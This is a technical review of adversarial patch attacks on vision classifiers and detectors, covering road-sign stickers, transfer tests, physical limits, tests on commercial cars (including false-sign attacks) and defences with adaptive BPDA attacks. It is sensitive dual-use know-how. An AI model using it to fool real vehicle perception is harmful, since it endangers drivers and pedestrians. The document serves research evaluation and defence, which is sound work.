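The 74.0% looks better than it is because the team tested transfer only with images that had already fooled the surrogate. On GTSRB-CNN, the attack's best success rate was 84.1%. If the 74.0% came from those patches, and the remaining images did not fool the second network either, the rate over all images would be about 62%. The team also drew ten successful examples per class from a test set with only five images per class, so some photographs must appear more than once, with patches from different stages of training.

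All four classifiers were also trained on the same images with the same random alterations, so they probably shared more features than an attacker could expect. The paper also reports no test of a plain ring of the same width. The border of a sign often has a distinctive colour, so covering it could cause errors whatever the ring's pattern.

### A claim of 99% on every architecture

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) claim over 99% targeted success on convolutional networks and transformers in a black-box setting. Their generator alters an ordinary picture to produce the target label while keeping the picture's appearance. To position the patch, they use Grad-CAM on a surrogate ResNet-50 to find the region most relevant to the target class.

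Whether this attack is black-box depends on which network is used to train the generator. The training algorithm updates the generator with the gradient of a loss whose main term is minus the logarithm of the target class's probability on the patched image. The algorithm does not specify which network supplies this probability, but elsewhere the paper describes it as the victim's. If the gradient passes through the victim, the attack is white-box, even though the patch position came from a surrogate.

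The results look more like those of white-box attacks than of transfer attacks. Patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, produced the target label on 99.7% of images for DenseNet-121, 98.4% for ViT-B/16 and 99.3% for Swin-B/16. In the tests by Labarbarie and colleagues, patches at least five times as large averaged no more than 49.1% on any group of networks, even when the surrogate was closely related to them. Such a large, sudden improvement is possible, but it would need a clear explanation of how the generator learned without the victim's gradients.

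The claim of 99% also does not hold for every case in the paper's table. With the small patch at the chosen position, the success rate on ViT-B/32 was only 33.4%. At random positions, small patches produced the target label on 5.0% of images for ResNet-50 and 2.7% for ViT-B/16. The rows for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 give identical results for random placement, which suggests a copying error. With 64 by 64 pixel patches at the chosen position, the success rate was above 99% on every network.

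### Separating transfer from occlusion

An untargeted transfer test, like any other patch test, needs plain-coloured and noise patches as controls, of the same size and in the same positions as the optimised patch. Another useful control is the optimised patch cut into small blocks and rearranged, which keeps its colours but destroys its larger shapes. The test should include every image that the victim model labels correctly without a patch, whether or not the optimised patch fooled the surrogate model on that image.

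Suppose the transferred patch fools the victim model on 300 of 1,000 images and the strongest control fools it on 220, a net gain of 80 images. A patch optimised directly on the victim gives an upper reference point. If that patch fools the victim on 700 images, its gain over the control is 480, and the transferred patch achieves about 17% of that gain.

A related test by Labarbarie and colleagues shows why patches should be in the same position when transfer results are compared. They placed transferred patches covering about 3% of the image in different positions and averaged the results over several attacks. Older convolutional networks classified 71.1% of images correctly with the patch in a corner and 61.5% with it in the centre. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 80.7%. The team argues that such a small patch hides too little of the image to explain the older networks' whole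 drop in accuracy. A plain patch in the same positions would have tested this.

For targeted attacks, the best control is a picture of the target object at the same size, as in the control row of the table above. LaVAN's 31.4% between older networks is well above the control's 2.9%, which is good evidence of transfer. Its 2.3% on ConvNeXt is more than four times the control's 0.5%, but is much less useful to an attacker.

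Testing a ResNet-34 patch on a ResNet-50 gives little evidence of how it would perform on an unknown system. Researchers should therefore exclude whole families of networks, as well as networks trained on different data, from the optimisation and use them as victims. They should also report each pair of surrogate and victim separately, because an average over 20 networks can be fairly high even when most of the successes come from networks closely related to the surrogate.

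## What limits a patch in the physical world

A patch in an image file reaches the classifier exactly as the optimiser produced it, but a printed patch first passes through a printer, a lens, a sensor and the software that crops and shrinks the picture. Each step removes different information, so a pattern can survive printing and still be lost in a photo taken from ten metres away.

### Ink and light

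White paper does not reflect all the light that falls on it, and black ink reflects some. If printed white has a value of 0.85 and printed black 0.05, a pattern that used the full range from 0 to 1 loses a fifth of its contrast. Printing affects fine differences more. If two neighbouring colours differ by 0.05 and the printer's error is 0.1, the difference may vanish or reverse.

For their edge patches, Ji and colleagues penalise colour values outside 32 to 223 (on a scale of 0 to 255), because printers reproduce extreme values less accurately. They wanted a ring that blends into the sign, so the printed colours had to match the file. RP2's optimiser instead produced solid black and white, which also makes sense because a black and white sticker has enough contrast to tolerate printing errors.

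Lighting changes the colours again. Low evening sun might leave red unchanged but reduce green to 85% and blue to 60%, which would turn the printed white into a pale orange, (0.85, 0.72, 0.51). Cameras correct much of this tint. Glare does more damage because it adds light to the whole surface. If it adds 0.3, the printed black rises to 0.35 and the white to 1.15, which the sensor records as 1. The contrast falls from 0.8 to 0.65, and differences between the brightest colours disappear.

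### How distance removes detail

In a simple camera model, an object of width W at distance Z is fW/Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. Eykholt and colleagues give the size of their Stop sign as 76 cm. With an assumed focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sign is 1,000 × 0.76 / 1.52 = 500 pixels wide at 5 feet (1.52 m). The table also shows the width in pixels of a 10 cm sticker and, if the sign fills a 32-by-32 classifier input, how many camera pixels fit across one input pixel.

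| Distance | Sign width in pixels | Sticker width in pixels | Camera pixels across one input pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft | 500 | 66 | 15.6 |
| 10 ft | 249 | 33 | 7.8 |
| 20 ft | 125 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 40 ft | 62 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 78 ft | 32 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 250 ft | 10 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Up to about 78 feet, the classifier's small input limits how much of a patch's detail it receives. Each input pixel covers 2.4 cm of the sign, however sharp the photograph is. A checkerboard of 1.2 cm black and white squares becomes plain grey, because each input pixel averages two black squares and two white ones. A 10 cm sticker is still four pixels wide.

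Beyond 78 feet, the camera's resolution limits how much of the patch's detail reaches the classifier. The software can enlarge the crop to 32 pixels but cannot restore detail that the sensor did not record. At 250 feet, where filming for the RP2 tests began, the whole sign is about 10 pixels wide. If a white sticker covers 40% of a camera pixel and the red sign covers the rest, the sensor records a dull pink instead of white.

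For a square input N pixels wide, the changeover happens at a distance of fW/N. If the sign filled Inception v3's 299-pixel input, this distance would be 2.5 m, or about 8 feet. A network with a larger input therefore lets the attacker use more detail, but only at close range. Doubling the focal length doubles these distances.

RP2's graffiti stickers failed mostly at 5 feet. Resolution cannot explain this, because the shrunken picture contains as much detail at 5 feet as at 40 feet. The cause must be something else that changes near the sign.

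### Angle, motion and cropping

Viewing angle may be one limit. A sign seen from 60 degrees to the side looks half as wide as it does from the front. Resizing the crop to a square restores the width but does not undo the perspective. At 5 feet and 60 degrees, the near edge of the sign is 1.2 m from the camera and the far edge 1.85 m, so the near edge looks about 55% taller. At 40 feet and the same angle, it looks only about 6% taller.

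Motion blur also grows as the camera nears the sign. Suppose a car travels at 20 mph, the centre of the sign is two metres to the side of the camera's path, and each exposure lasts a hundredth of a second. When the sign is 10 m ahead, the blur is 1.8 pixels on a sign 76 pixels wide. At 3 m, it is 20 pixels on a sign 253 pixels wide. Resizing the sign to 32 pixels wide reduces the blur to 0.8 and 2.5 pixels respectively, so blur at close range can smear a sticker four pixels wide. This may have contributed to RP2's drive-by failures within about 5 feet, though the optimisation had also favoured greater distances.

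In most cameras, each sensor pixel measures only red, green or blue, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. This also removes some of the colour difference between adjacent pixels, even in a sharp, still photograph.

Before classifying a sign, the software has to crop it out of the scene. If the crop is off by 5% of the sign's width, the pattern moves by 1.6 pixels in a 32-pixel input and by 15 pixels in a 299-pixel one. In the RP2 team's test with pseudo-random crops, the attacker's chosen label appeared less often, but LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100%.

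Finally, a car can base its decision on several frames. Eykholt and colleagues expect it to classify every few frames and take a majority vote. If a patch has a 60% chance of fooling the classifier in each frame, independently of the others, it fools the classifier in most of five frames 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, it does so only 32% of the time. Voting therefore helps a patch only if it works in more than half of the frames. Real frames are not independent, however, and the order of the failures matters. RP2's stickers failed at the end of the approach, when a car might already have taken its vote.

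### What each method allows for

The table compares the three attacks with this path.

| Step | LaVAN | GDPA | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Network-domain values unprintable, image-domain values between 0 and 1 | Values between 0 and 1 | Printability score |
| Lighting | Nothing | Nothing | Photographs in varied light, synthetic brightness changes |
| Distance and angle | Random positions for universal patches, no change of size or angle | One position for each image | Photographs from many distances and angles |
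| Cropping | Random positions may help universal patches | Nothing | Synthetic random crops in the final version |
| Successive frames | One pattern for all images in the universal version | New pattern and position for each image | One pattern for all views |

Printing removes the advantage of LaVAN's network-domain patches. If the brightest printable white is 0.85, a pixel that the optimiser set to 6 keeps only about a seventh of its influence.

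Shifting one of LaVAN's single-image patches by one pixel restored the original label. If a 76 cm sign filled the 299-pixel input, one pixel would correspond to 2.5 mm on its surface, and no one could place a sticker and aim a moving camera that precisely.

The universal image-domain patches are the best candidates for printing, because they still work when the image or position changes. Their size would still be a problem, because Karmon and colleagues optimised and tested them at a single size, while the share of the frame that a sticker covers changes with distance. A sticker that covers 2% of the frame at one distance covers 0.5% at twice that distance and 8% at half of it.

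GDPA needs the image before it can generate the pattern, and by the time an attacker had printed and attached the patch, the light and camera position would have changed. The generator may also place the patch where no surface can hold a sticker.

The transparency of a GDPA patch is easier to reproduce on a flat surface of known colour, where the attacker can print the blended colours on an opaque sticker. The blend holds from any angle because the sticker and the surface lie in the same plane. If the patch overlaps both a face and the wall behind it, the blend is right from only one viewpoint.

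RP2 covers the most steps, but it needs photographs of the object. These are easy to get for a Stop sign, since every sign of that design looks much the same. For the coffee mug, the attacker needs the mug itself or an identical one. RP2 also leaves out the detector that has to find the sign before the classifier can label it.

### Can a printed pattern fool a detector?

A detector scores many overlapping boxes across the scene, so hiding a sign from it requires changing its output for every box that fits the sign. In 2017, Lu and colleagues tested printed adversarial road signs on detectors and concluded that such signs could not fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that their own paper dealt only with classifiers, and pointed to an improved version of RP2 that attacked the detector YOLO and needed no cropping. Later that year, Lu and some of the same co-authors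 published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made the best measurements of these limits in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They rebuilt the detector version of RP2 and two newer attacks, SIB and FTE, because none of the original teams had released code. They then printed the patterns, placed them on Stop signs outdoors and measured how often each detector missed the sign. These white-box results are percentages of frames.

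| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |

Detectors are not immune, but between 5 and 10 m the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames despite RP2's stickers, so an approaching car would usually detect the sign before reaching it. The classifier results had suggested that RP2 was weakest within about 5 feet, but against a detector its weak range was wider and began much further away.

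### Printed edge patches and thin strokes

The physical test by Ji and colleagues shows how much success a patch can lose even at close range. They printed signs with their edge patches on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight with a phone, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, head-on and at 15 degrees to either side. They cropped the photographs and gave them to the four classifiers from their digital tests, all of which had correctly labelled photographs of the clean prints.

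The patches, made on GTSRB-CNN, fooled that network in 78.3% of cases, ResNet50 in 51.7%, ResNet18 in 46.7% and MobileNetV3 in 43.3%. This shows directly that a printed patch can fool a model other than the one it was made on. However, the team printed the patches that had transferred best in digital tests, so the rates for an average patch would probably be lower. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 60, so they may come from as few as 60 photographs.

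If the printed signs were about 20 cm wide, they filled as much of the view as a full-size Stop sign seen from about 6 to 19 feet away. The attack weakened with distance but hardly changed with angle. Ji and colleagues suspect it weakened because the small prints lost image quality further away. That can hardly be the whole reason, because a sign of that size should still be several hundred pixels wide at 1.5 m in a phone picture 3,072 pixels wide, well above the classifiers' 128-pixel input.

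Cropping may partly explain this. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, or about five pixels in the classifier's input. A crop that cuts slightly into the sign could remove much of the ring but would leave a sticker near the middle intact.

The optimisation also covered a narrower range of conditions than a road would present. At each step, the team averaged over four random changes, with rotations up to 15 degrees, size changes of 10% and brightness changes of 20%. The test angles fell within the training range, but the test distances varied by a factor of three.

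Gupta and colleagues report a much larger loss with STROKE, an attack that draws thin coloured rectangles. They photographed attacked images with a Pixel 7 phone from a fixed distance of 20 cm, without tilt, and classified the photographs with ResNet-50. STROKE's untargeted success rate fell from 99% on the digital images to 46% on the photographs. The rate for IMPACT, a rival attack with irregular patches, fell from 85% to 52%, leaving it ahead of STROKE on the photographs.

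One likely cause of the loss is that STROKE stops working on an image as soon as the label changes. If the original class has a logit of 5.0 and the wrong class 5.1 when the search stops, a small change in colour that lowers the wrong class's logit by 0.2 restores the original label. Attacks that continue until they reach high confidence, or that average over many conditions, leave a wider margin. Viewpoint cannot explain the loss, because the camera never moved.

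The strokes are also usually two pixels wide. If a stroke lands half a pixel off the grid when the software resizes the photograph, it becomes one full pixel with a half-strength pixel on each side. A solid patch 30 pixels wide would change only at its border.

Gupta and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and do not claim that the strokes would work as physical markings. They also do not report how often ResNet-50 mislabelled photographs of clean images, so some of the 46% may come from the photography rather than the strokes.

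### Tests on commercial cars

In a production car, an attacker also has to deal with a detector, software that tracks signs over time, and a model whose weights are unknown to them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-classification system, using signs made without access to the system's weights. The result comes from one car, so the same signs might not fool others.

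Wang and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, from popular brands in the United States. They used their rebuilt versions of RP2, SIB and FTE to hide Stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They optimised each pattern on one of two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN. On sunny afternoons, on the roof of a parking structure, they drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph from about 50 m away. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

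Not every car recognised both types of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The team tested each combination three times. RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5 both hid the Stop sign from the same car in all three tests. The other 28 combinations failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

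Three failures in three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, because the true success rate could still be as high as 71% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Together, 84 failures in 90 runs are strong evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general. The two combinations that succeeded show that the cars are not uniformly safe. RP2 had transferred between research models less than 20% of the time, yet it worked in every run against one of the cars.

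### A car that remembers

Wang and colleagues showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A hiding attack therefore has to work whenever the car could recognise the sign, because one clear view is enough for the car to store it.

Suppose the car has five independent chances to recognise a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with a probability of 50%. The probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, and the probability of that is about 97%.

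To apply this to measured data, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n stretches with hiding rates f<sub>i</sub>. The probability that the sign stays hidden is then

SysHA = Π<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub><sup>d/(nvt)</sup>

where d is the length of the approach, v the car's speed and t the shortest view that the car stores. The ratio d/(vt) is the number of separate chances to recognise the sign. For RP2's white-box rates in the table above, at 30 mph and with t = 1 second, the result is about 15%. With t = 0.5 seconds, it is about 2%.

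Averaged over a range of speeds and values of t, RP2's estimated rate is 6.6%, compared with 56.8% from a simple average over the frames. FTE's falls from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. These estimates are rough because the formula treats the chances as independent, although the real cars gave the same result in all three runs of every combination, and because the team knows only that t is at most one second.

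Memory does not fully explain the failures on the real cars either. The one car without it resisted all six attacks the team tried on it, while the only car the attacks fooled had it. In those six cases, at least, the patterns probably did not transfer. The low speed also made it harder to hide the sign. At 5 mph, the car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, but less than four seconds at 30 mph, so it has far more chances to recognise the sign at the lower speed. The attacks might do somewhat better at normal road speeds.

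Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that make a classifier mistake one sign for another, as RP2's original stickers do. They point out that the outcome would depend on how the car handles conflicting labels. Keeping the first label would favour RP2's stickers, which worked well at a distance. If later labels replace the first, the stickers' failures near the sign would let the car correct its mistake, though perhaps too late to stop.

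A later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), reports far more success with false signs. It tested an attack called DiffSign on the sign-recognition systems of two commercial brands. The team drove each car past the pattern ten times per scenario, on a sunny afternoon, and cleared the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs overall.

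This is consistent with the 6.67%. DiffSign only needs the car to recognise a false sign once, and the car's memory then helps the attacker. Its pattern is also a sign-like image, very different from a small patch that must overpower a real sign. Together, the two studies suggest that adding a sign is much easier than hiding one, as the formula predicts.

### Has any attack met every condition?

Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) argued in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* that no published attack had met four conditions at once in a realistic physical test. The patch should affect objects it does not touch, which they call a contextual effect. It should withstand changes in light and weather, and also changes in position, angle and size. The attacker should have limited knowledge of the model.

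One set of digital experiments used patches covering about 6% of the image, placed in the top left corner, and measured how well the detector YOLOv2 found people elsewhere in the picture. The strongest of three attacks lowered its average precision, a score that falls with missed people and false detections, from 76.1% to 59.5%. When the same patch was used against a YOLOv2 with different weights, the score was 75.6%, almost as high as without a patch. Moving the patch to the opposite corner also removed most of the effect, leaving a drop from 80.0% to 75.9%. These results cover only one detector, which was already old, but they show that a patch's effect on objects elsewhere in the image can easily depend on one set of weights and one position.

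The criticism also applies to earlier work on classifiers. The printed toaster patch had a contextual effect, but only in a white-box demonstration with no reported success rate. RP2's attack was also white-box, and its stickers were placed on the sign itself.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, which optimises one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and adjusts the weight given to each detector during training. In digital tests on SSD, which was not used in training the patch, it lowered mean average precision to 32.1%. Plain grey, white and random-noise patches left it between 52.1% and 56.9%, so most of the drop comes from the pattern rather than from covering the object.

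However, AdvAD does not meet the 2022 standard. The patch sits at the centre of each object, so these figures do not measure a contextual effect. Zhu and colleagues also printed patches and tested them indoors and outdoors, on people and vehicles. They describe the success rates as high but give only example pictures, so a reader cannot tell how often the patches failed or whether failures depended on light or angle.

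The tests on cars come closer in one respect, because the attackers did not know the models' weights. But Wang and colleagues put their patterns directly on the signs and tested only in bright sun, and the DiffSign team also drove on a sunny afternoon. The edge patches of Ji and colleagues transferred to other networks after printing, but they were also placed on the sign and tested only in daylight.

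So none of these later tests meets all four conditions. How much this matters depends on the threat. To hide pedestrians from a car, a patch on a wall needs a contextual effect, and there is only weak evidence that a printed patch can produce one reliably. An attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign does not need a contextual effect, but it is still unclear whether the pattern works in rain, at dusk, at normal driving speed and on more than one model of car.

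## How defences fare against the three attacks

Designers of defences have to assume something about the patch, such as that it resembles patches the classifier was trained on, that it stands out from its surroundings, or that it fits inside one small region. An attacker who can violate the assumption usually gets past the defence. All the tests below were digital, so none measures protection against RP2's printed stickers.

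### Training on patches

Adversarial training looks for weights for the classifier f that solve

min<sub>f</sub> E [ max<sub>δ</sub> J(f(x′), y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the most damaging pattern, and in the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the weights that minimise the resulting loss. Suppose the attacker can cover either the eyes or the mouth of a face. One set of weights gives a loss of 1.7 when the eyes are covered and 0.1 when the mouth is covered, and another gives 1.1 and 0.9. The first set has the lower average loss, but the attacker will always cover the eyes, so the second set is better under this objective because its worst loss is 1.1.

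The usual version trains on faint noise made with PGD, which gives limited protection against patches. Wu and colleagues trained on patches made with ROA instead, and called the result Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA). It needs a position search and a new optimisation for every training image. Li and Ji replaced this step with GDPA's generator G:

min<sub>f</sub> max<sub>G</sub> E [ J(f(x′), y) ]

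The generator learns to fool the current classifier, the classifier then learns from the generator's patches, and the two steps repeat. GDPA is fast enough to make long training practical, and Li and Ji ran 1,000 epochs on faces and 5,000 on road signs.

The table gives each classifier's accuracy, in per cent. The eyeglasses attack ran for 300 steps and the digital sticker attack for 1,000.

| Training | Faces, clean | Eyeglasses | Signs, clean | Stickers | ImageNet, clean | LaVAN 1% | LaVAN 2% | LaVAN 5% |
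|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 24.3 | 76.6 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| PGD noise | 97.3 | 36.6 | 97.5 | 42.5 | 62.4 | 45.4 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| DOA, gradient search | 99.2 | 81.9 | 95.6 | 82.8 | 61.9 | 52.8 | 51.1 | 47.3 |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 99.0 | 85.9 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 62.0 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 50.6 |
| GDPA generator | 99.6 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 94.6 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 53.2 |

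DOA and GDPA training used only square patches, yet both protected well against eyeglass frames and groups of stickers. GDPA's lead over DOA was largest on the eyeglass frames. One likely reason is that GDPA's generator tends to place patches near facial features, so the classifier was trained on patches close to where the frames sit.

The 41.4% for ordinary training is the 1% LaVAN result that is inconsistent with the paper's main attack comparison. LaVAN may have been too weak in this column, which would make the defended classifiers look more robust than they are. The effect on the GDPA-trained classifier is probably small, though, because its accuracy was still 56.9% against a 2% patch. A 2% patch can do anything a 1% patch can, so a stronger 1% attack should not push accuracy much below that.

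On ImageNet, all the defended classifiers lost more than 14 points of clean accuracy. If a share q of the images carries 2% LaVAN patches, GDPA training improves overall accuracy only when

56.2q > 14.4(1 − q)

where 56.2 is the gain on attacked images and 14.4 the loss on clean ones. The break-even point is about 20%. A defender may still accept the loss if a single successful attack would be very costly.

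The attacks used in training may not be the main cause of this loss. The four defended classifiers were trained on very different attacks, but their clean accuracies all lie between 61.9% and 62.4%. Li and Ji's ImageNet training set had only 10,000 images, ten per class, and further training on so few images could damage a classifier by itself. Further training on the same images without attacks would have measured that damage.

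The GDPA-trained face classifier also resisted faint noise surprisingly well. When PGD could change pixel values by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, this classifier kept 94.6% accuracy, while the DOA classifier fell to 0%. Li and Ji suggest that the patches placed in different positions during training together act somewhat like an attack on the entire image. But raising the limit from 2 to 16 lowered accuracy only from 95.1% to 94.5%, which is a suspiciously small drop. The test used a step size of 20. If that is on the same scale as the limits, every step was larger than the limit, and the search may have been too coarse to find noise that would have worked.

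Training on patches protects less well when the attacker's patches differ from those in training. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, studied networks that store their weights with fewer bits. Training on patches reduced the success rate of 8-by-8-pixel LaVAN patches on a full-precision network from 88.2% to 40.4%. When the attacker made the patches on a 4-bit network, which the training had not covered, the rate rose to 62.1%.

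Wu and colleagues regard their digital results as a lower bound on robustness to physical attacks. That seems reasonable when the same attack is carried out physically, but a physical attacker can choose a different one.

### Finding the patch and repairing the image

Other defences leave the classifier alone and clean the image first. Local gradient smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues proposed in 2018, assumes that a patch has more abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels than the rest of the picture. (These changes are also called gradients, but they have nothing to do with the gradient of the loss.)

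The defence measures how sharply the image changes at each pixel and rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1. It then divides this map g into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets every block with an average of 0.1 or less to zero. Finally, it darkens the remaining areas:

D(x) = x⊙(1 − λg)

where λ controls the strength and the program clips λg to at most 1. Take a pixel with a value of 0.9 and a g of 0.4, in a block that averages 0.3. With λ = 2.3, its new value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.072, which is nearly black. The same pixel in a block averaging 0.05 would stay at 0.9.

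With this setting, Inception v3's accuracy rose from 11.00% to 70.90% under 2% LaVAN patches and from 0.78% to 69.37% under 4% patches. Clean accuracy fell from 75.61% to 71.05%, probably because fur, lettering and fences also have sharp edges.

*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) relies on a different sign of tampering. It shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, then restores it to full size with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into natural-looking pictures. Natural areas come back much as they were, but the fine structure of an adversarial patch does not.

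DiffPAD estimates the size of the patch by counting the pixels that changed by more than a threshold τ. The threshold rises with the average squared change E over the whole image:

τ = 0.066E + 14.9

If E is 200, the threshold τ is 28.1. If 2,500 pixels changed by more than τ, DiffPAD assumes the patch is 50 by 50 pixels. It slides a square of that size across the image to find where it contains the most pixels that changed by more than 9, a fixed threshold. The diffusion model then paints over that area to match its surroundings. DiffPAD treats an image with a restoration error below 62 as clean.

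Fu and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images on ConvNeXt and on Swin-V2, a transformer. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes JPEG compression as a simple alternative defence.

| Defence | ConvNeXt, clean | LaVAN | GDPA | Swin-V2, clean | LaVAN | GDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 3.9 | 77.1 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 75.7 |
| JPEG | 77.3 | 73.9 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 75.8 |
| DiffPAD | 82.3 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.1 |

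Against LaVAN, DiffPAD restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The GDPA results are a much weaker test of the defence, because GDPA lowered the undefended networks' accuracy by only seven or eight points. DiffPAD recovered 3.3 and 4.4 of those points.

DiffPAD also assumes a single patch that fits inside a square. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that eyeglass frames break this assumption, and RP2's scattered rectangles do too. Speed is another limitation, because DiffPAD takes 2.45 seconds per image and a car at 20 mph travels about 22 metres in that time.

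### Patches that do not stand out

Dutta and Zhang tested six defences that try to locate the patch before classification. The patches covered 14% of the image, and the attacker had made them on ResNet-50 without accounting for any defence. The table shows how often, in per cent, the defended network still gave the attacker's target label. Without a defence, the rates were 100% for LaVAN and 93.7% for the partly transparent version of GDPA.

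| Defence | What it uses to find the patch | LaVAN | GDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Dense, irregular detail | 50.9 | 67.1 |
| Jujutsu | Saliency map | 0.3 | 94.0 |
| SAC | Network trained to outline patches | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Digital watermarking | Saliency map | 54.0 | 1.3 |
| DIFFender | Text-guided diffusion model | 53.2 | 57.0 |
| DiffPAD | Restoration error | 39.8 | 52.1 |

Which attack looks stronger depends on the defence. Jujutsu stopped almost every LaVAN patch but had no effect on GDPA, while digital watermarking did far better against GDPA than against LaVAN. A defence paper that reports results against only one of the two attacks can therefore mislead readers.

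DiffPAD also did much worse here than in its original tests. The patches were twice as large as the largest ones Fu and colleagues had used to test how well it locates patches, and ResNet-50 is an older network than ConvNeXt or Swin-V2.

Dutta and Zhang's own barely visible patches produced the target label in most cases against all six defences. Defences that search for conspicuous regions have little to detect when a patch blends into the picture. In about 70% of the images, the point Grad-CAM rated most important lay outside the patch.

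### When the attacker knows about the defence

A defence that cleans the image turns the classifier into f(D(x′)), where D is the cleaning step. If the attacker optimises a patch against f alone, the test shows only whether D disrupts a patch that wasn't designed to survive cleaning. An adaptive attacker optimises the patch against f and D together. Until someone tests the defence this way, its reported accuracy is at best an upper limit on its accuracy against such an attacker.

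Some cleaning steps make gradient-based attacks difficult because they have no useful gradient. If the defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, 0.47 and 0.48 both become 0.5, so changing one to the other has no effect on the output. An attacker can get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the real defence when computing the loss but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient.

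Naseer and colleagues tested several defences both ways on Inception v3, with 2% LaVAN patches. The first two columns of figures give accuracy, and the last gives the success rate of an attack that uses BPDA, where lower is better for the defender.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, unaware attack | Success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 88.0% |
| Median filter | 70.6% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
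| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 73.3% |
| Reduced colour depth | 72.8% | 13.4% | 83.0% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.8% | 67.7% | 25.6% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.1% | 70.9% | 18.0% |

The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It lowered the success rate by only 13 percentage points against an attacker who knew about the filter, although it had seemed to undo most of the damage.

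With digital watermarking, the network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. This is because the defence alters the most salient region of an image, which is usually the object when there is no patch.

The 18% for local gradient smoothing is less reassuring than it looks, because BPDA suits this defence badly. BPDA relies on D(x) being close to x, and smoothing turns much of the patch nearly black. Earlier work cited in *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) got past the defence by including the smoothing step in the optimisation. Naseer and colleagues did run an adaptive test, which many teams omit, but a stronger one was available.

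DiffPAD's results against adaptive attacks need the same caution. Fu and colleagues used 512 images that Inception v3 had labelled correctly and ran LaVAN with BPDA for 100 steps. DiffPAD kept 88.3% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for DIFFender and 20.3% for Jedi. The figures for the other defences come from the DIFFender paper, so the attacks may not have been identical. Here too, BPDA treats the cleaned image as roughly the same as the patched one, although DiffPAD cuts the patch out and paints over the gap. A better adaptive attack would try to keep DiffPAD from finding the patch. Dutta and Zhang's results suggest that even an attacker who isn't targeting DiffPAD can do this.

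Adversarial training has no separate cleaning step, so an ordinary white-box attack on the trained classifier already accounts for the defence. The accuracies of the DOA and GDPA classifiers are therefore somewhat more trustworthy than those of cleaning methods that have not been tested against attacks that account for the cleaning step.

### Masking with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a given kind can change the classifier's answer, whatever the patch's pattern and however much the attacker knows. The best-known example for patches is *PatchCleanser* (2021), which works with any image classifier. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the approach to images with several labels, still describes *PatchCleanser* as the state of the art for single-label classification.

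PatchCleanser covers part of the image with a blank mask and asks the classifier for a label, then repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions have to be close enough together that at least one mask hides the entire patch. For a patch up to p pixels wide and masks placed every s pixels, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the minimum width of the mask as

m = p + s − 1

Suppose an image is a single row of ten pixels and the patch is at most two pixels wide. If the masks start three pixels apart, each must be four pixels wide. Mask A covers pixels 1 to 4, B covers 4 to 7, and C covers 7 to 10. Every pair of neighbouring pixels lies completely under at least one mask.

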